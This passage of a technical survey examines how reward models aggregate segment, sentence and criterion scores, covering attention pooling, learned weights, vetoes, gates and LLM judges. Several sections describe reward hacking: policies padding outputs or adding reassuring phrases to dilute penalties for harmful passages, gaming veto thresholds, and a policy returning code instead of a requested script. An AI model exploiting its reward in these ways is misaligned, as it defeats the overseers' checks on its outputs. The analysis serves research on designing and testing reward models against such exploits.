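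The best temperature ranged from 0.03 for a dataset covering 14 subjects to 0.2 for the human-labelled solutions and 1 for the Math-Shepherd data. On the Math-Shepherd data, raising the temperature improved results on the hardest problems and worsened them on grade-school ones. The researchers suggest that spreading credit more evenly helps when solutions contain many errors, but makes the scorer more likely to flag correct steps as errors. A developer still needs some step labels to choose the temperature, even though training does not use them.

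### Correct answers after flawed reasoning

Final answers are an imperfect substitute for labels on the reasoning. A flawed solution that reaches the right answer is labeled as if every prefix were sound. Training then lowers the fault probabilities of its steps, and under a combining rule close to the maximum, most of the reduction is on the steps that the scorer correctly flagged.

The researchers measured the effect by replacing some of the sound solutions in the human-labelled data with flawed ones while still labelling them as correct. The average F1 fell from 64.3 to 62.4 with 5% replaced, and to 62.0 with 20% replaced. This suggests the scorer can tolerate a moderate amount of such noise, at least when the mislabelled solutions are otherwise like the rest. A particular kind of flaw that usually leads to right answers could be harder to learn to detect.

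Some flawed solutions reach the right answer because a later step corrects the mistake. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* allows for this by estimating two probabilities at each step: b_t, that the step breaks a sound solution, and c_t, that it repairs a faulty one. The probability g_t that the solution is sound after step t is then

g_t = g_(t−1)·(1 − b_t) + (1 − g_(t−1))·c_t

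If g is 0.1 after an error and the next step has a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05, g rises to about 0.82. If repair is impossible, the final g is the product of (1 − b_t) over all steps, where b_t is the break probability at step t, so noisy-or pooling is a special case. The outcome label trains only the final g directly, but the training signal reaches earlier steps through the formula.

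The researchers trained one version with outcome labels and human step labels, and another with outcome labels alone. Removing the step labels lowered best-of-N accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.2%, but it lowered ProcessBench F1 from 65.8 to 56.2. Best-of-N used only the final step's score, which outcome labels train directly, so it could not show that the earlier scores had become less accurate. Preventing repairs lowered F1 by only 1.3 points, but it also reduced accuracy by 3.3 points when the scorer guided a step-by-step search.

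### Learning from totals

The label on a whole output can also be a number instead of a verdict. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) trained models to recover the reward at each moment of a simulated task from the total reward for the whole attempt. In one task, an agent earns rewards in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key. The state shows only the agent's position, so the model has to remember whether the agent has collected the key.

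The main models predict a reward at each moment and add up the predictions. A sum gives every moment the same correction, as the mean does, but here the labels are also sums. Attempts that spend different amounts of time in the treasure zone have different totals, which helps the model learn where the reward comes from. A yes/no label would provide much less information.

Early and colleagues compared these models with one that predicts the total directly and estimates each reward as the change in the predicted total. The errors below for the key task are mean squared errors.

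| Model | Error in totals | Error in rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, adds up rewards | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts the total directly | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, adds up rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Same, with direct access to the current state | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model with the most accurate totals had ten times the reward error of the best model and predicted rewards hardly better than the model without memory.

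Early and colleagues also trained agents on the learned rewards. In a task that required a spacecraft to land, take off again and hover, only agents trained with the last model in the table reliably learned to hover. The labels came from known reward functions rather than from people, whose overall ratings may not be sums of segment scores.

### Whether the scorer learns segment labels at all

A model can predict bag labels perfectly for the wrong reason. Raff and Holt built a test for one such error. In training, every negative bag contains an obvious marker, and positive bags contain a slightly less obvious true signal. In the test data, the marker appears in the positive bags instead. A model that follows the standard assumption ignores the marker, because only the presence of a positive instance can make a bag positive.

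Four popular models, including one with attention pooling, ranked the training bags perfectly and then ranked every positive test bag below every negative one. They had learned that a missing marker means "positive". A fifth model failed to learn the task. CausalMIL, a more recent model designed around the standard assumption, passed, as did a simple network that scores each instance separately and takes the maximum.

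A reward model with the same flaw could learn that a reassuring phrase means an output has no faults, and a policy could then raise its reward by adding the phrase. Raff and Holt describe a similar attack on antivirus software, in which attackers add harmless content to malicious files. Max pooling prevents this kind of exploit only if the scorer scores each segment in isolation. If the scorer also takes the preceding text as input, an added phrase can still lower the fault probabilities of later segments.

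Passing the test does not prove that a model is sound, because one older method passed even though it ignores the standard assumption by design. The max-pooling network also failed a harder test in which a bag was positive only if it contained two different kinds of instance. It would have the same difficulty with an answer whose only fault is that two sentences contradict each other.

Jang and Kwon, in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, measured instance accuracy using bags of handwritten digits. One attention-based model, TransMIL, had an F1 of 0.85 for bags but only 0.22 for instances. Conjunctive pooling, which multiplies each instance's prediction by a learned weight, scored 0.79 for bags and 0.64 for instances. They also argue that conjunctive pooling is the only one of the five types they studied that can learn instance labels in general. Their definition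 of learnability requires a method to work for every distribution of data, so a method that fails it may still work on a particular task. On the human-labelled maths solutions, the softmax-weighted sum found errors better than conjunctive pooling did.

Training can fail to find a good scorer even when the combining rule is suitable. In *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025) created bags of 15 to 45 instances in which the only sign of a positive bag was in one of 768 features, in three neighboring instances. They could calculate the best possible predictions for this data. Even after training on 10,000 bags, models with max, mean and attention pooling remained at least 0.04 below the optimum on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, and TransMIL, which can compare neighboring instances, remained at least 0.03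 below. TransMIL came close to the optimum when Harvey and colleagues set its parameters by hand, so the model could represent a good solution that training had failed to find.

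## Learned weights over segments

Instead of choosing a fixed rule, a developer can train a model to weight each segment. The model learns the weights from labels on whole outputs, so they reflect whatever helped predict those labels.

### Attention pooling

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, compute the weights and the prediction in four steps:

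1. A neural network turns each segment into a list of numbers h_i, called an embedding.
2. A small network turns each embedding into an attention score, e_i = u·tanh(M·h_i). Training sets the matrix M and the vector u, and the function tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1.
3. A softmax turns the attention scores into weights, a_i = exp(e_i) / (exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_n)).
4. A classifier makes its prediction from the weighted average of the embeddings, a_1·h_1 + … + a_n·h_n.

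Three segments with attention scores of 0, 0 and 2 get weights of about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The weights add up to one so that the number of segments does not change the scale of the average. A segment can therefore gain weight only if others lose it. The weights add up to one even when the output is flawless, so a high weight does not by itself indicate a fault.

Dilution can still happen. If a harmful segment has an attention score of 3 and all the others have 0, its weight is 0.51 in an output of 20 segments but only 0.09 in an output of 200.

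The method does not guarantee that a worse segment gets more weight. Ilse and colleagues write that the segments responsible for a positive label should "ideally" get high weights, but training compares only the final prediction with the label. If the classifier is linear, a segment's contribution is its weight times the value the classifier gives its embedding. Training on the label cannot distinguish a weight of 0.5 and a value of −2 from a weight of 0.1 and a value of −10, because both give a contribution of −1.

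The weights can still be informative. On 100 images of colon tissue, attention pooling classified 90.4% correctly, compared with 86.0% for the best method that used the mean or maximum. In an example image, the patches with high weights largely matched the cells that experts had marked. On 58 breast cancer images, the best attention model was 1.4 points ahead of mean pooling, which is within the margin of error.

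### Sentence rewards from preferences

Preference labels record only which of two responses is better. Reward models usually learn from these labels through the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 at σ(R_1 − R_2), where R_1 and R_2 are the responses' rewards.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, use such labels to train a model that scores sentences. Let V_i be the model's score for the prompt and the first i sentences, and V_0 its score for the prompt alone. Each sentence's score is the change it makes, V_i − V_(i−1), and the reward is

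R = w_1·(V_1 − V_0) + … + w_n·(V_n − V_(n−1))

If every weight is 1, the intermediate scores cancel and R is V_n − V_0. V_0 depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. This leaves V_n, an ordinary score for the whole response. Weights of 1/n give (V_n − V_0)/n, where n is the number of sentences.

Qiu and colleagues avoid this by learning unequal weights. The model computes a query vector from the full response and, for each sentence, a key vector from the text up to the end of that sentence. A softmax over the products of the query with each key gives the weights. This is meant to give a sentence more weight when the text up to that point is close in meaning to the full response, so a worse sentence does not necessarily get more weight.

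Suppose that V starts at 0 and is 0.6, 1.0, −0.8 and −0.2 after each of four sentences. The third sentence is harmful and lowers V by 1.8.

| Weights of the four sentences | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 | −1.10 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.42 |

The sentence scores are the same in every row, so correct local scores do not guarantee a low reward for a harmful response.

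Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preferences for 64,000 prompts. It beat a whole-response model by an average of 2.7% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. Equal weights would have reproduced a whole-response score, so the gain must come from the learned weights or from the end-of-sentence markers that the researchers added to the text.

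They also trained language models on the rewards, multiplying each sentence's score by its weight. A low weight therefore also shrinks the penalty for a bad sentence during reinforcement learning. The resulting policy won 58.5% of comparisons with a policy trained on whole-response rewards, but only 51.4% after a correction for length.

Another experiment, without the markers, gives weaker support for the weights. The table shows win rates against the policy trained on whole-response rewards.

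| How the reward model combines scores | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of V_1 to V_n | 57.6% | 49.8% |
| Learned weights on V_1 to V_n | 52.7% | 49.8% |
| Learned weights on the changes in V | 54.9% | 52.2% |

The first two rows differ only in their weights, and learning the weights did not help in that comparison. The best length-corrected result came from using both learned weights and the scoring of changes.

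Yin and colleagues chose a plain average for their segment reward model because the preferred responses in their data seemed better on average. They advise choosing the rule separately for each task and dataset. Their main ablations did not vary the aggregation rule, so they do not show whether learned weights would have done better.

One ablation did change how much a bad segment counts. Yin and colleagues normally divide a segment's reward equally among its tokens. When they gave every token the full reward, which in effect weights segments by length, answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 shrank from 2,257 characters to 1,795. When they gave one token the whole reward and the rest zero, answers grew to 2,666. They noticed that long answers during training typically contained a few very negative segments. They suggest that repeating the reward exaggerated those penalties and that the zeros diluted them.

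### Learning from the distribution of scores

A model can also learn from the whole distribution of local scores. An early example, *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), presents a detector for summaries that don't match their source document. It estimates how strongly each document sentence supports each summary sentence.

The simpler version takes the highest support score for each summary sentence and averages these scores. In one example, three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the summary's score to 0.985.

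The convolution version sorts each summary sentence's support scores into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin, so it can distinguish a sentence with one strong match and many weak ones from a sentence with several moderate matches. This raised average accuracy on six datasets from 72.1% to 74.4%, with consistent and inconsistent summaries weighted equally, but accuracy on one dataset fell from 70.4% to 64.7%. Laban and colleagues also note that the convolution version makes it harder to trace a low score to a particular document sentence.

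The learned weights only combine the support scores within each summary sentence. The method still averages over summary sentences, so dilution remains. In the simpler version, taking the minimum over summary sentences did worse than averaging them (68.8% against 72.1%).

A developer could apply the same idea to the segments of an output by counting how many fall in each score range and learning a weight for each range. This can penalize very low scores much more than a mean does. But multiplying counts by weights is the same as giving each segment the weight of its range and adding up the weights, so good segments can still offset a bad one. Using shares instead of counts brings back dilution, because a bad segment then matters less in a longer output. A network with more layers could avoid both problems by basing the score on whether the lowest range is empty.

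### Combining judges and criteria

Learned weights can also combine judges or rubric criteria. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined ten language-model judges, each judging one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The target ratings came from a language model playing 14 personas, not from people.

| Method | Share of rating variance explained |
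|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35.3% |
| Mean of ten judges | 49.8% |
| Linear regression | 54.4% |
| Sum of a learned curve for each judge | 57.5% |
| Small neural network | 57.8% |

The learned methods beat the mean, although linear regression accounts for more than half of the improvement. The learned curves show that the harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least, which Sprejer and colleagues call "a concerning finding for safety-critical applications".

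This shows that a learned combination can largely ignore a safety judge, but it doesn't show why. The personas' ratings may have depended little on harm, or harmlessness may have varied too little among the 2,000 examples to help predict the ratings. Importance was also measured by statistical significance, which depends on how often a quality varies and not on how serious a failure would be.

Weights can also change from one example to the next. In *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), a small network gives each judge a weight for each output, then combines the judges' probabilities for every possible score. Across ten test conditions, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights. Fixed unequal weights reached 0.341, which was not significantly worse than the learned ones, so it is less clear that the weights need to vary between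 examples. One reason they might is that the single set of weights *JudgeProfile* (2026) learns for each judge cannot represent priorities that depend on the question.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, give more weight to confident judges and leave responses out of training when the judges disagree strongly. Their method beat each individual judge they tried, while a plain average did not beat the best one. The design suggests, however, that if only one judge notices a harm, the disagreement could exclude the harmful response, so the policy would get no penalty for it.

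Correcting the influence of each criterion can also make rankings worse. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale every criterion so that satisfying it added the same amount to the average score. The share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because rescaling amplified the noise in criteria that the judge could barely assess. Their method caps how far any criterion can separate two responses, and it ranked responses better than the alternatives they tested. However, a cap could also limit the penalty for a severe failure.

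### What learned weights can hide

Suppose the reward is a weighted average of local scores, with softmax weights. The effect of a segment's attention score on the reward is

∂R/∂e_i = a_i·(s_i − R)

Giving a segment more attention raises the reward if the segment scores above the current total, and lowers it otherwise. If raters prefer a response because they overlooked a harmful passage, training raises the response's reward, and can do so by giving the harmful passage less attention. The reward model then learns to repeat the raters' oversight, even if its local score for the passage is correct.

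The penalty a reward model learns for a harm depends on how often raters notice it. Suppose two responses are equally good except that one contains a harm. Raters reject that response whenever they notice the harm and otherwise choose at random. If they notice it with probability q, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry penalty is log((1 + q)/(1 − q)).

| Raters notice the harm | They reject the harmful response | Learned penalty |
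|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 95% | 2.94 |

A style that raters prefer 60% of the time gets a bonus of 0.41, twice the penalty for a harm they notice 10% of the time. These figures are calculated from the model's formula, not measured in an experiment.

Even attentive raters cannot determine the weight of a harm they hardly ever see. If one response in 10,000 contains it, a dataset of 64,000 pairs has about 13 examples. If the dataset has none, every penalty for the harm fits the labels equally well. The weight then depends on the model's starting point, any pressure towards small weights, and what the model learned from similar text.

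Researchers who design learned weights have recognized this problem. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that errors on any single criterion are too sparse to adjust its weight reliably, so it adjusts weights for groups of criteria with the same severity and role. Each group also has a base weight that rises with severity. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics with weights. Rewarding the model only for scoring the preferred response higher does not ensure that its weights reflect the right priorities, so the method adds a separate reward for ranking the priorities correctly.

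Another solution is to set weights without examples of failures. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, ask a language model which of two criteria is more important, repeat this for every pair, and calculate weights from the answers. A rare harm can then get a high weight even if it never appears in the data. The method treats the preferred criterion in every pair as more important by the same fixed ratio, so the largest weight can be at most the square of that ratio times the smallest. With a ratio of 3, one criterion can weigh at most nine times as much as another.

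These weights depend only on the prompt and the rubric, so a response cannot change them. Attention weights do depend on the response, which may let a policy draw weight away from a failure. Suppose an output has nine ordinary segments that each score 0.9, with attention scores of 0, and one harmful segment that scores 0.1, with an attention score of 2. The harmful segment's weight is 0.45 and the reward is 0.54. If the policy adds one segment that scores 0.9, with an attention score of 4, the harmful segment's weight falls to 0.10 and the reward rises to 0.82. The policy would have to add about 55 ordinary segments to get the same effect.

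Qiu and colleagues' model computes the query from the full response, so a closing sentence could also change how the model divides the weights among all the earlier sentences. None of the experiments here shows a policy learning to do this. The closest evidence is Raff and Holt's test, in which an attention model relied on a harmless marker. That test demonstrates the weakness only in a classifier, so it is still an inference that a policy would find and exploit it.

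### Testing the weights with inserted harm

A developer can look for these failures by inserting a known harmful segment into clean outputs and recording its local score, its weight and the change in the total. If the other segments' scores stay the same and their weights shrink in proportion, the total should fall by

a·(R − s)

where R is the original total, and a and s are the inserted segment's weight and score. In an output that scores 0.9, a harmful segment with a score of 0.1 and a weight of 0.05 should lower the total by 0.04.

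| Local score | Weight | Fall in the total | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Large | The model handles this case correctly |
| Low | Low | Small | The weights hide the harm |
| High | Any | Small | The local scorer misses the harm |
| Low | High | Small | The insertion changed other segments' scores or relative weights |

The test needs several variations:

- **Position.** The developer inserts the same segment near the beginning, in the middle and at the end.
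- **Length.** Outputs of 5, 20 and 100 segments show how quickly the weight falls as the output grows.
- **A neutral control.** Any insertion can change the weights, so the developer also inserts a harmless sentence of similar length at the same place and compares the results.
- **Replacement.** An inserted sentence may attract attention because it doesn't fit the text. Rewriting an existing sentence to make it harmful avoids this.
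- **Competing passages.** Adding a striking but harmless passage tests whether it draws weight away from the harm.

The harmful segments should include kinds that are rare or absent in the training data, because the labels constrain their weights least. If the model pools embeddings, as Ilse and colleagues' does, there is no local score to record. The change in the total is then a more reliable measure than the weight, because a segment with a high weight may have little effect on the classifier's output. The developer should repeat the test on the policy's own outputs as training proceeds, since a policy that learns to redirect attention will write text unlike the original test outputs.

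## Vetoes and gates

A developer who knows which failures are unacceptable can write them into the aggregation rule instead of relying on a model to learn to weight them heavily. Ordinary scores determine the reward, but a veto cancels or caps it when a judge finds one of these failures. A gate withholds or reduces credit unless the output meets a condition.

In the running example, suppose a veto sets the reward to zero if any segment scores below 0.2. Answer A falls from 0.86 to 0, and answer B stays at 0.80. Using the minimum also ranks B higher, but it lets even a merely weak segment determine the score. An answer with 19 segments at 0.9 and one dull segment at 0.5 scores 0.88 with the veto, which is higher than B, but only 0.50 under the minimum.

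### Automatic failure in translation

Professional translation reviewers use the same combination. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework called MQM, in which a reviewer marks each error as neutral, minor, major or critical. By default, these add 0, 1, 5 and 25 penalty points, and the reviewer divides the total by the number of words. In one example, a translation passes with up to 10 points per 1,000 words.

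A critical error in a translation makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm. If the translation is scored only on points, one critical error is enough to fail a 1,000-word sample, but a 2,500-word sample with no other errors passes. Reviewers often work with samples of 500 to 20,000 words, so this problem arises in practice. Many systems therefore automatically fail any translation with a critical error.

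Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, graded 60 machine translations of the Greek physician Galen with and without automatic failure. Their score is

score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5·major + 25·critical) / words

and the pass mark is 87. In a passage of 215 words, about the length they used, one critical error costs 11.6 points, so an otherwise perfect translation passes with 88.4. Automatic failure cut the pass rate from 96.7% to 86.7% on a theoretical work and from 63.3% to 43.3% on a book of drug recipes.

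Automatic failure for a critical error changed none of the "high pass" grades, which start at 95. In any passage under 500 words, a critical error deducts more than five points, so the score was already below 95. Zainaldin and colleagues recommend automatic failure when readers cannot check the Greek. The points alone may better serve experts who can find and correct an isolated error.

### Multiplying the reward by zero

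Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply a veto to rubrics. Some of their criteria measure ordinary quality, and others forbid a particular way of hacking the reward. If v_j is 1 when the output satisfies anti-hacking criterion j and 0 when it does not, the reward is

R = (share of all criteria satisfied) × v_1 × … × v_m

The judge writes the anti-hacking criteria during training. For each prompt, it compares the highest-scoring output with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the output seems to exploit a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a new one. For example, when a user wanted a sports broadcast script, the policy returned Python code, because the rubric required only a script. The judge then added a criterion that ruled out programming scripts. When the judge finds no hack, it writes a sharper quality criterion instead.

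The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base on three instruction-following benchmarks, where higher scores are better. The three middle rows leave out the sharper quality criteria.

| Reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Anti-hacking criteria, averaged with the rest | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Anti-hacking criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
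| Vetoes, without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |
| Full method | 10.7 | 83.9 | 3.15 |

The veto beat averaging on all three benchmarks. Li, Song and colleagues explain that averaging lets the policy make up for a hack by satisfying other criteria. On Arena-Hard, however, the veto is not the main source of the full method's gain, since the sharper quality criteria reached 9.3 without any anti-hacking criteria.

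### Essential criteria first

A gate can also require something good instead of forbidding something bad. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide the criteria for questions about images into essential and additional ones. Their reward is

R = m_content × m_format × (w_1·s_1 + … + w_n·s_n)

The content gate m_content is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The format gate m_format is 0 if the response falls into a repetition loop or mixes languages.

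The content gate stops additional criteria from making up for a failed essential one, as they can under Gunjal and colleagues' weighted sum.

Yu and colleagues compared their whole method with training on final answers alone. On three training datasets, their method raised average accuracy across 15 benchmarks by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points. The method also changes how the judge checks criteria and rescales its scores, so the comparison does not show whether the gate caused these gains.

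### Cancelling the gain without paying for compliance

If a developer adds a reward term for avoiding the hack, the policy can earn points just by satisfying the detector. Ban, Hsu and colleagues avoid this with a one-sided veto in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026). They train image generators on three rewards: a learned model of human preferences, a checklist of what the prompt requested, and a checklist of what the image should not add. They standardize each reward so that an average image scores about zero.

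Let z be the preference reward, and let v be 1 if a detector finds a known hack and 0 otherwise. The veto replaces z with

z − v·max(z, 0)

The veto would lower a hacked image's preference reward from 1.5 to 0, but would leave a reward of −0.5 unchanged. An image without the hack keeps its preference reward and gets no bonus. The veto affects only the preference reward, which the hack was exploiting, so a hacked image can still have a positive total from the two checklist rewards.

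The detectors check for garbled or unrequested text, and for photographic realism when the prompt asks for another style. Each applies only to prompts where the behavior would be a fault. The table shows how often a judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the trained model's images to those of the original FLUX.2 model. The columns are for two preference models.

| Use of the detectors | Arena reward model | PickScore |
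|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added reward for compliance | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| One-sided veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| One-sided veto on every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% |

Rewarding compliance did much worse than the veto, and the result was the same with a second judge, GPT-5.4. But the veto did not beat training without detectors on overall win rate. It did change the model's strengths, with clean text accounting for 9% of its wins, compared with 3% without the detectors. Averaging the weights of the two models gave the best results, 66.0% and 62.6%. These figures come from single training runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

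### Gates on length and repetition

A gate does not have to be all-or-nothing. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in the *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, train a model to transcribe document pages. They multiply each of seven content scores by three factors:

credit = content score × g_over × g_under × g_rep

The first two factors depend on the length of the output, n, and of the reference transcription, n*, both in characters.

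| Factor | Length ratio ρ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g_over | n / (n* + 167) | 1 up to ρ = 1.5, then (4 − ρ)/2.5, reaching 0 at ρ = 4 |
| g_under | (n + 250) / n* | 1 from ρ = 0.6, below that 0.3 + 0.7·(ρ − 0.2)/0.4, with a floor of 0.3 |
| g_rep | – | 1 minus the share of the output that is runaway repetition |

If the reference has 3,000 characters, an output of 9,000 characters keeps 46% of its content credit even if it repeats nothing. An output of 1,500 keeps 97%, and one of 500 keeps 39%. The gate therefore barely reduces the credit for an output half as long as the reference, although the missing text can still lower the content scores themselves.

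### When a large penalty can replace a veto

A developer can also subtract a penalty M from the reward when the judge finds a specified failure. If the ordinary reward runs from 0 to 1, any M above 1 ranks every output with the failure below every output without it. In a rubric with a fixed set of criteria, the penalty has to exceed the total weight of the other criteria. For best-of-N selection, a penalty this large works as well as a veto if at least one sample lacks the failure.

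Padding makes the penalty ineffective if the developer averages the penalty with the other segment scores. The table compares a veto with two penalties. One subtracts 1 after averaging, and the other replaces the harmful segment's score of 0.1 with −10 before averaging.

| Output | Mean | Veto | Penalty after averaging | Penalty before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.36 |
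| A, padded to 200 segments at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the penalty inside the average, A overtakes B once it has 110 segments. Under a sum, a policy can also outweigh any fixed penalty if it can keep adding segments that earn credit. Subtracting 10 from A's total of 17.2 leaves 7.2, below B's 16.0, but ten more segments at 0.9 bring A to 16.2.

The size of a weight can be misleading, because its effect depends on how the penalty compares with the pass mark and whether the penalty shrinks as the text gets longer. The European Parliament's translation evaluations multiply minor errors by 50, major ones by 150 and critical ones by 1,500. A critical error therefore counts as much as 30 minor ones, close to MQM's 25.

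### Failures nobody has named

A veto catches only the failures it was designed to detect. Ban and colleagues wrote their two detectors after examining 205 cases in which their earlier model failed. A policy trained with these detectors can still exploit the preference model in ways those cases did not include. ProRubric's failure clauses, which a language model writes before training, have the same limit.

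CARE adds criteria to its list during training, but slowly. Each criterion applies to one prompt and takes effect when that prompt next comes up, about 94 steps later. Each prompt comes up only about three times in a 300-step run. The judge also checks only the highest-scoring output, so it can miss a hack in a slightly lower-scoring one.

### False alarms

A wrong verdict on one of 20 equally weighted criteria changes a mean by 0.05, but it takes away the whole reward if that criterion is a veto. As with the minimum, each added check gives a clean output another chance to fail by mistake.

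Yu and colleagues trained their judge to apply rubrics, and it was right on 95.0% of criteria. With about three criteria per question, it got all of them right for only 87.3% of responses. Some mistakes open the gate when it should stay closed. On responses written to fool the judge, it wrongly gave credit in 18.0% of its checks.

In the CARE experiment, other leading models agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about hacking when there was a reference answer, but only 65.3% when there wasn't. The policy trained on the less reliable vetoes scored below the one trained on the fixed rubric on InfoBench and FollowBench, which suggests that a veto can be worse than none if the judge often misidentifies the failure.

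A detector can also correctly identify a feature that shouldn't count against the image. For example, photographic realism is a fault in a storybook illustration but a merit in a portrait photo. When Ban and colleagues applied their detectors to every prompt, the win rate fell by 7.6 points with the Arena reward model but hardly changed with PickScore.

### Just above the threshold

With a veto at 0.2, raising the score of A's harmful segment from 0.1 to 0.21 increases A's reward from 0 to 0.87. A then scores higher than B, although the segment is still poor. Reinforcement learning would therefore push the policy strongly to just above the threshold, but only weakly beyond it.

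Group-relative training makes this worse. Suppose seven outputs in a GRPO group score from 0.80 to 0.86 and a veto sets the eighth to zero. That zero pulls the group's mean below the other seven scores, so all seven get positive advantages, from 0.27 to 0.49. Training reinforces even the weakest, which may have only narrowly avoided a veto.

The exact form of a threshold can have odd effects. Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within a group before applying the gate. Suppose two essential criteria measure how closely the response matches a reference text, scores on both range from 0.90 to 1.00 within the group, and the pass threshold is below 0.90. By their formulas, a response with 0.98 on both gets a rescaled score of 0.9 on each. These count as two partial scores, so its reward is zero. A response with 1.00 on one and 0.90 on the other has only one partial score and keeps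 its reward.

### Groups in which every output fails

As with the minimum, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every output gets zero. In groups of eight, this happens 0.4% of the time when the policy's failure rate is 50%, 43% of the time when it is 90%, and 92% of the time when it is 99%. A veto therefore works best on failures that the policy already avoids fairly often.

When every output in a group contains the failure, reducing the rewards instead of cancelling them restores a signal, but not one that teaches the policy to avoid the failure. If the rule multiplies every reward by 0.2, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the factor, so the policy learns to improve the ordinary quality of outputs that still contain the failure. A fixed penalty has the same effect. The one-sided veto also leaves the checklist rewards in place, but these do not teach the policy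 to avoid the hack.

The rescaling in Yu and colleagues' method partly solves the problem. If every response fails an essential criterion but their scores differ, the best one gets a rescaled score of 0.5, just enough to pass the gate if it has no other shortfall. The policy can then learn from the least bad attempt, but a response can now earn a reward without meeting all the essential criteria.

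No weighting helps when the responses all fail in the same way. Rangapur and colleagues sampled eight transcriptions per page before reinforcement learning and found 1,215 pages on which all eight were similarly poor. Leaving out the pages where the samples agreed gave mixed results. The model already transcribed most of those pages correctly.

### Empty replies

An empty reply contains no harmful advice, invented citations or garbled text, so it can avoid every veto that forbids something. Whether it scores well overall depends on the rest of the reward. Rangapur and colleagues warn that a penalty for short outputs can make an empty page score higher than half a page.

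Suppose half a page earns 0.3 for its content and loses 0.4 for being short, so it scores −0.1. If the length check skips empty pages because it has nothing to compare, an empty page scores 0, which is higher than half a page. A gate avoids this because it multiplies credit instead of subtracting from it. Half a page then keeps nearly all of its 0.3, and an empty page still scores 0. OCRia-1 therefore uses only the gate for short outputs, though it also has a direct penalty for long ones.

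The same team found related problems when testing other parts of the reward. Checks with nothing to compare used to return a middle score, which gave an empty answer a quarter of the total. A check on reading order can pass an empty page because nothing is out of order. A penalty for unfinished tables, used alone, would have penalized cutting a table short more than omitting it, so the team also penalized missing rows.

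CARE's formula could reward an empty reply, because its anti-hacking criteria also count in the average. If a rubric has five ordinary criteria and five anti-hacking criteria that each prohibit something, an empty reply gets 5/10, or 0.5, when the judge decides that it breaks none of the prohibitions. An answer that satisfies all five ordinary criteria but breaks one prohibition gets zero. The one-sided veto would give the empty reply no credit for compliance, and an essential criterion that requires a correct answer would reject it.

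## Judging the whole output at once

A developer can avoid choosing a rule by asking one judge to read the whole output and return a single score. That score still depends on many passages, so the judge combines its impressions of them by some unwritten rule, which can change with the judge, the prompt or the length of the text.

### Estimating an unwritten rule

A developer can estimate the rule by making one segment worse and measuring how far the overall score falls. If the segment's quality drops by d in an output of n segments, a fall of about d/n suggests that the judge averages the segments. A fall that stays the same however many segments there are suggests something closer to a sum or a minimum.

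Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, ran a similar experiment on seven language models. They altered one sentence in a Wikipedia passage of up to 19 sentences, for example by inserting "not". Each model then rated how similar the altered passage was to the original, from 0 to 100. A judge that averaged over k sentences and gave the altered one zero would return

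100 × (k − 1) / k

which is 50 for two sentences and about 95 for 19.

All seven models gave longer passages higher scores on average. When the surrounding sentences came from the original article, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged above this line at every length, while the older GPT-4o fell below it at nearly every length. For passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or more, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high. Two models from the same company can therefore differ greatly in how much they dilute the same change.

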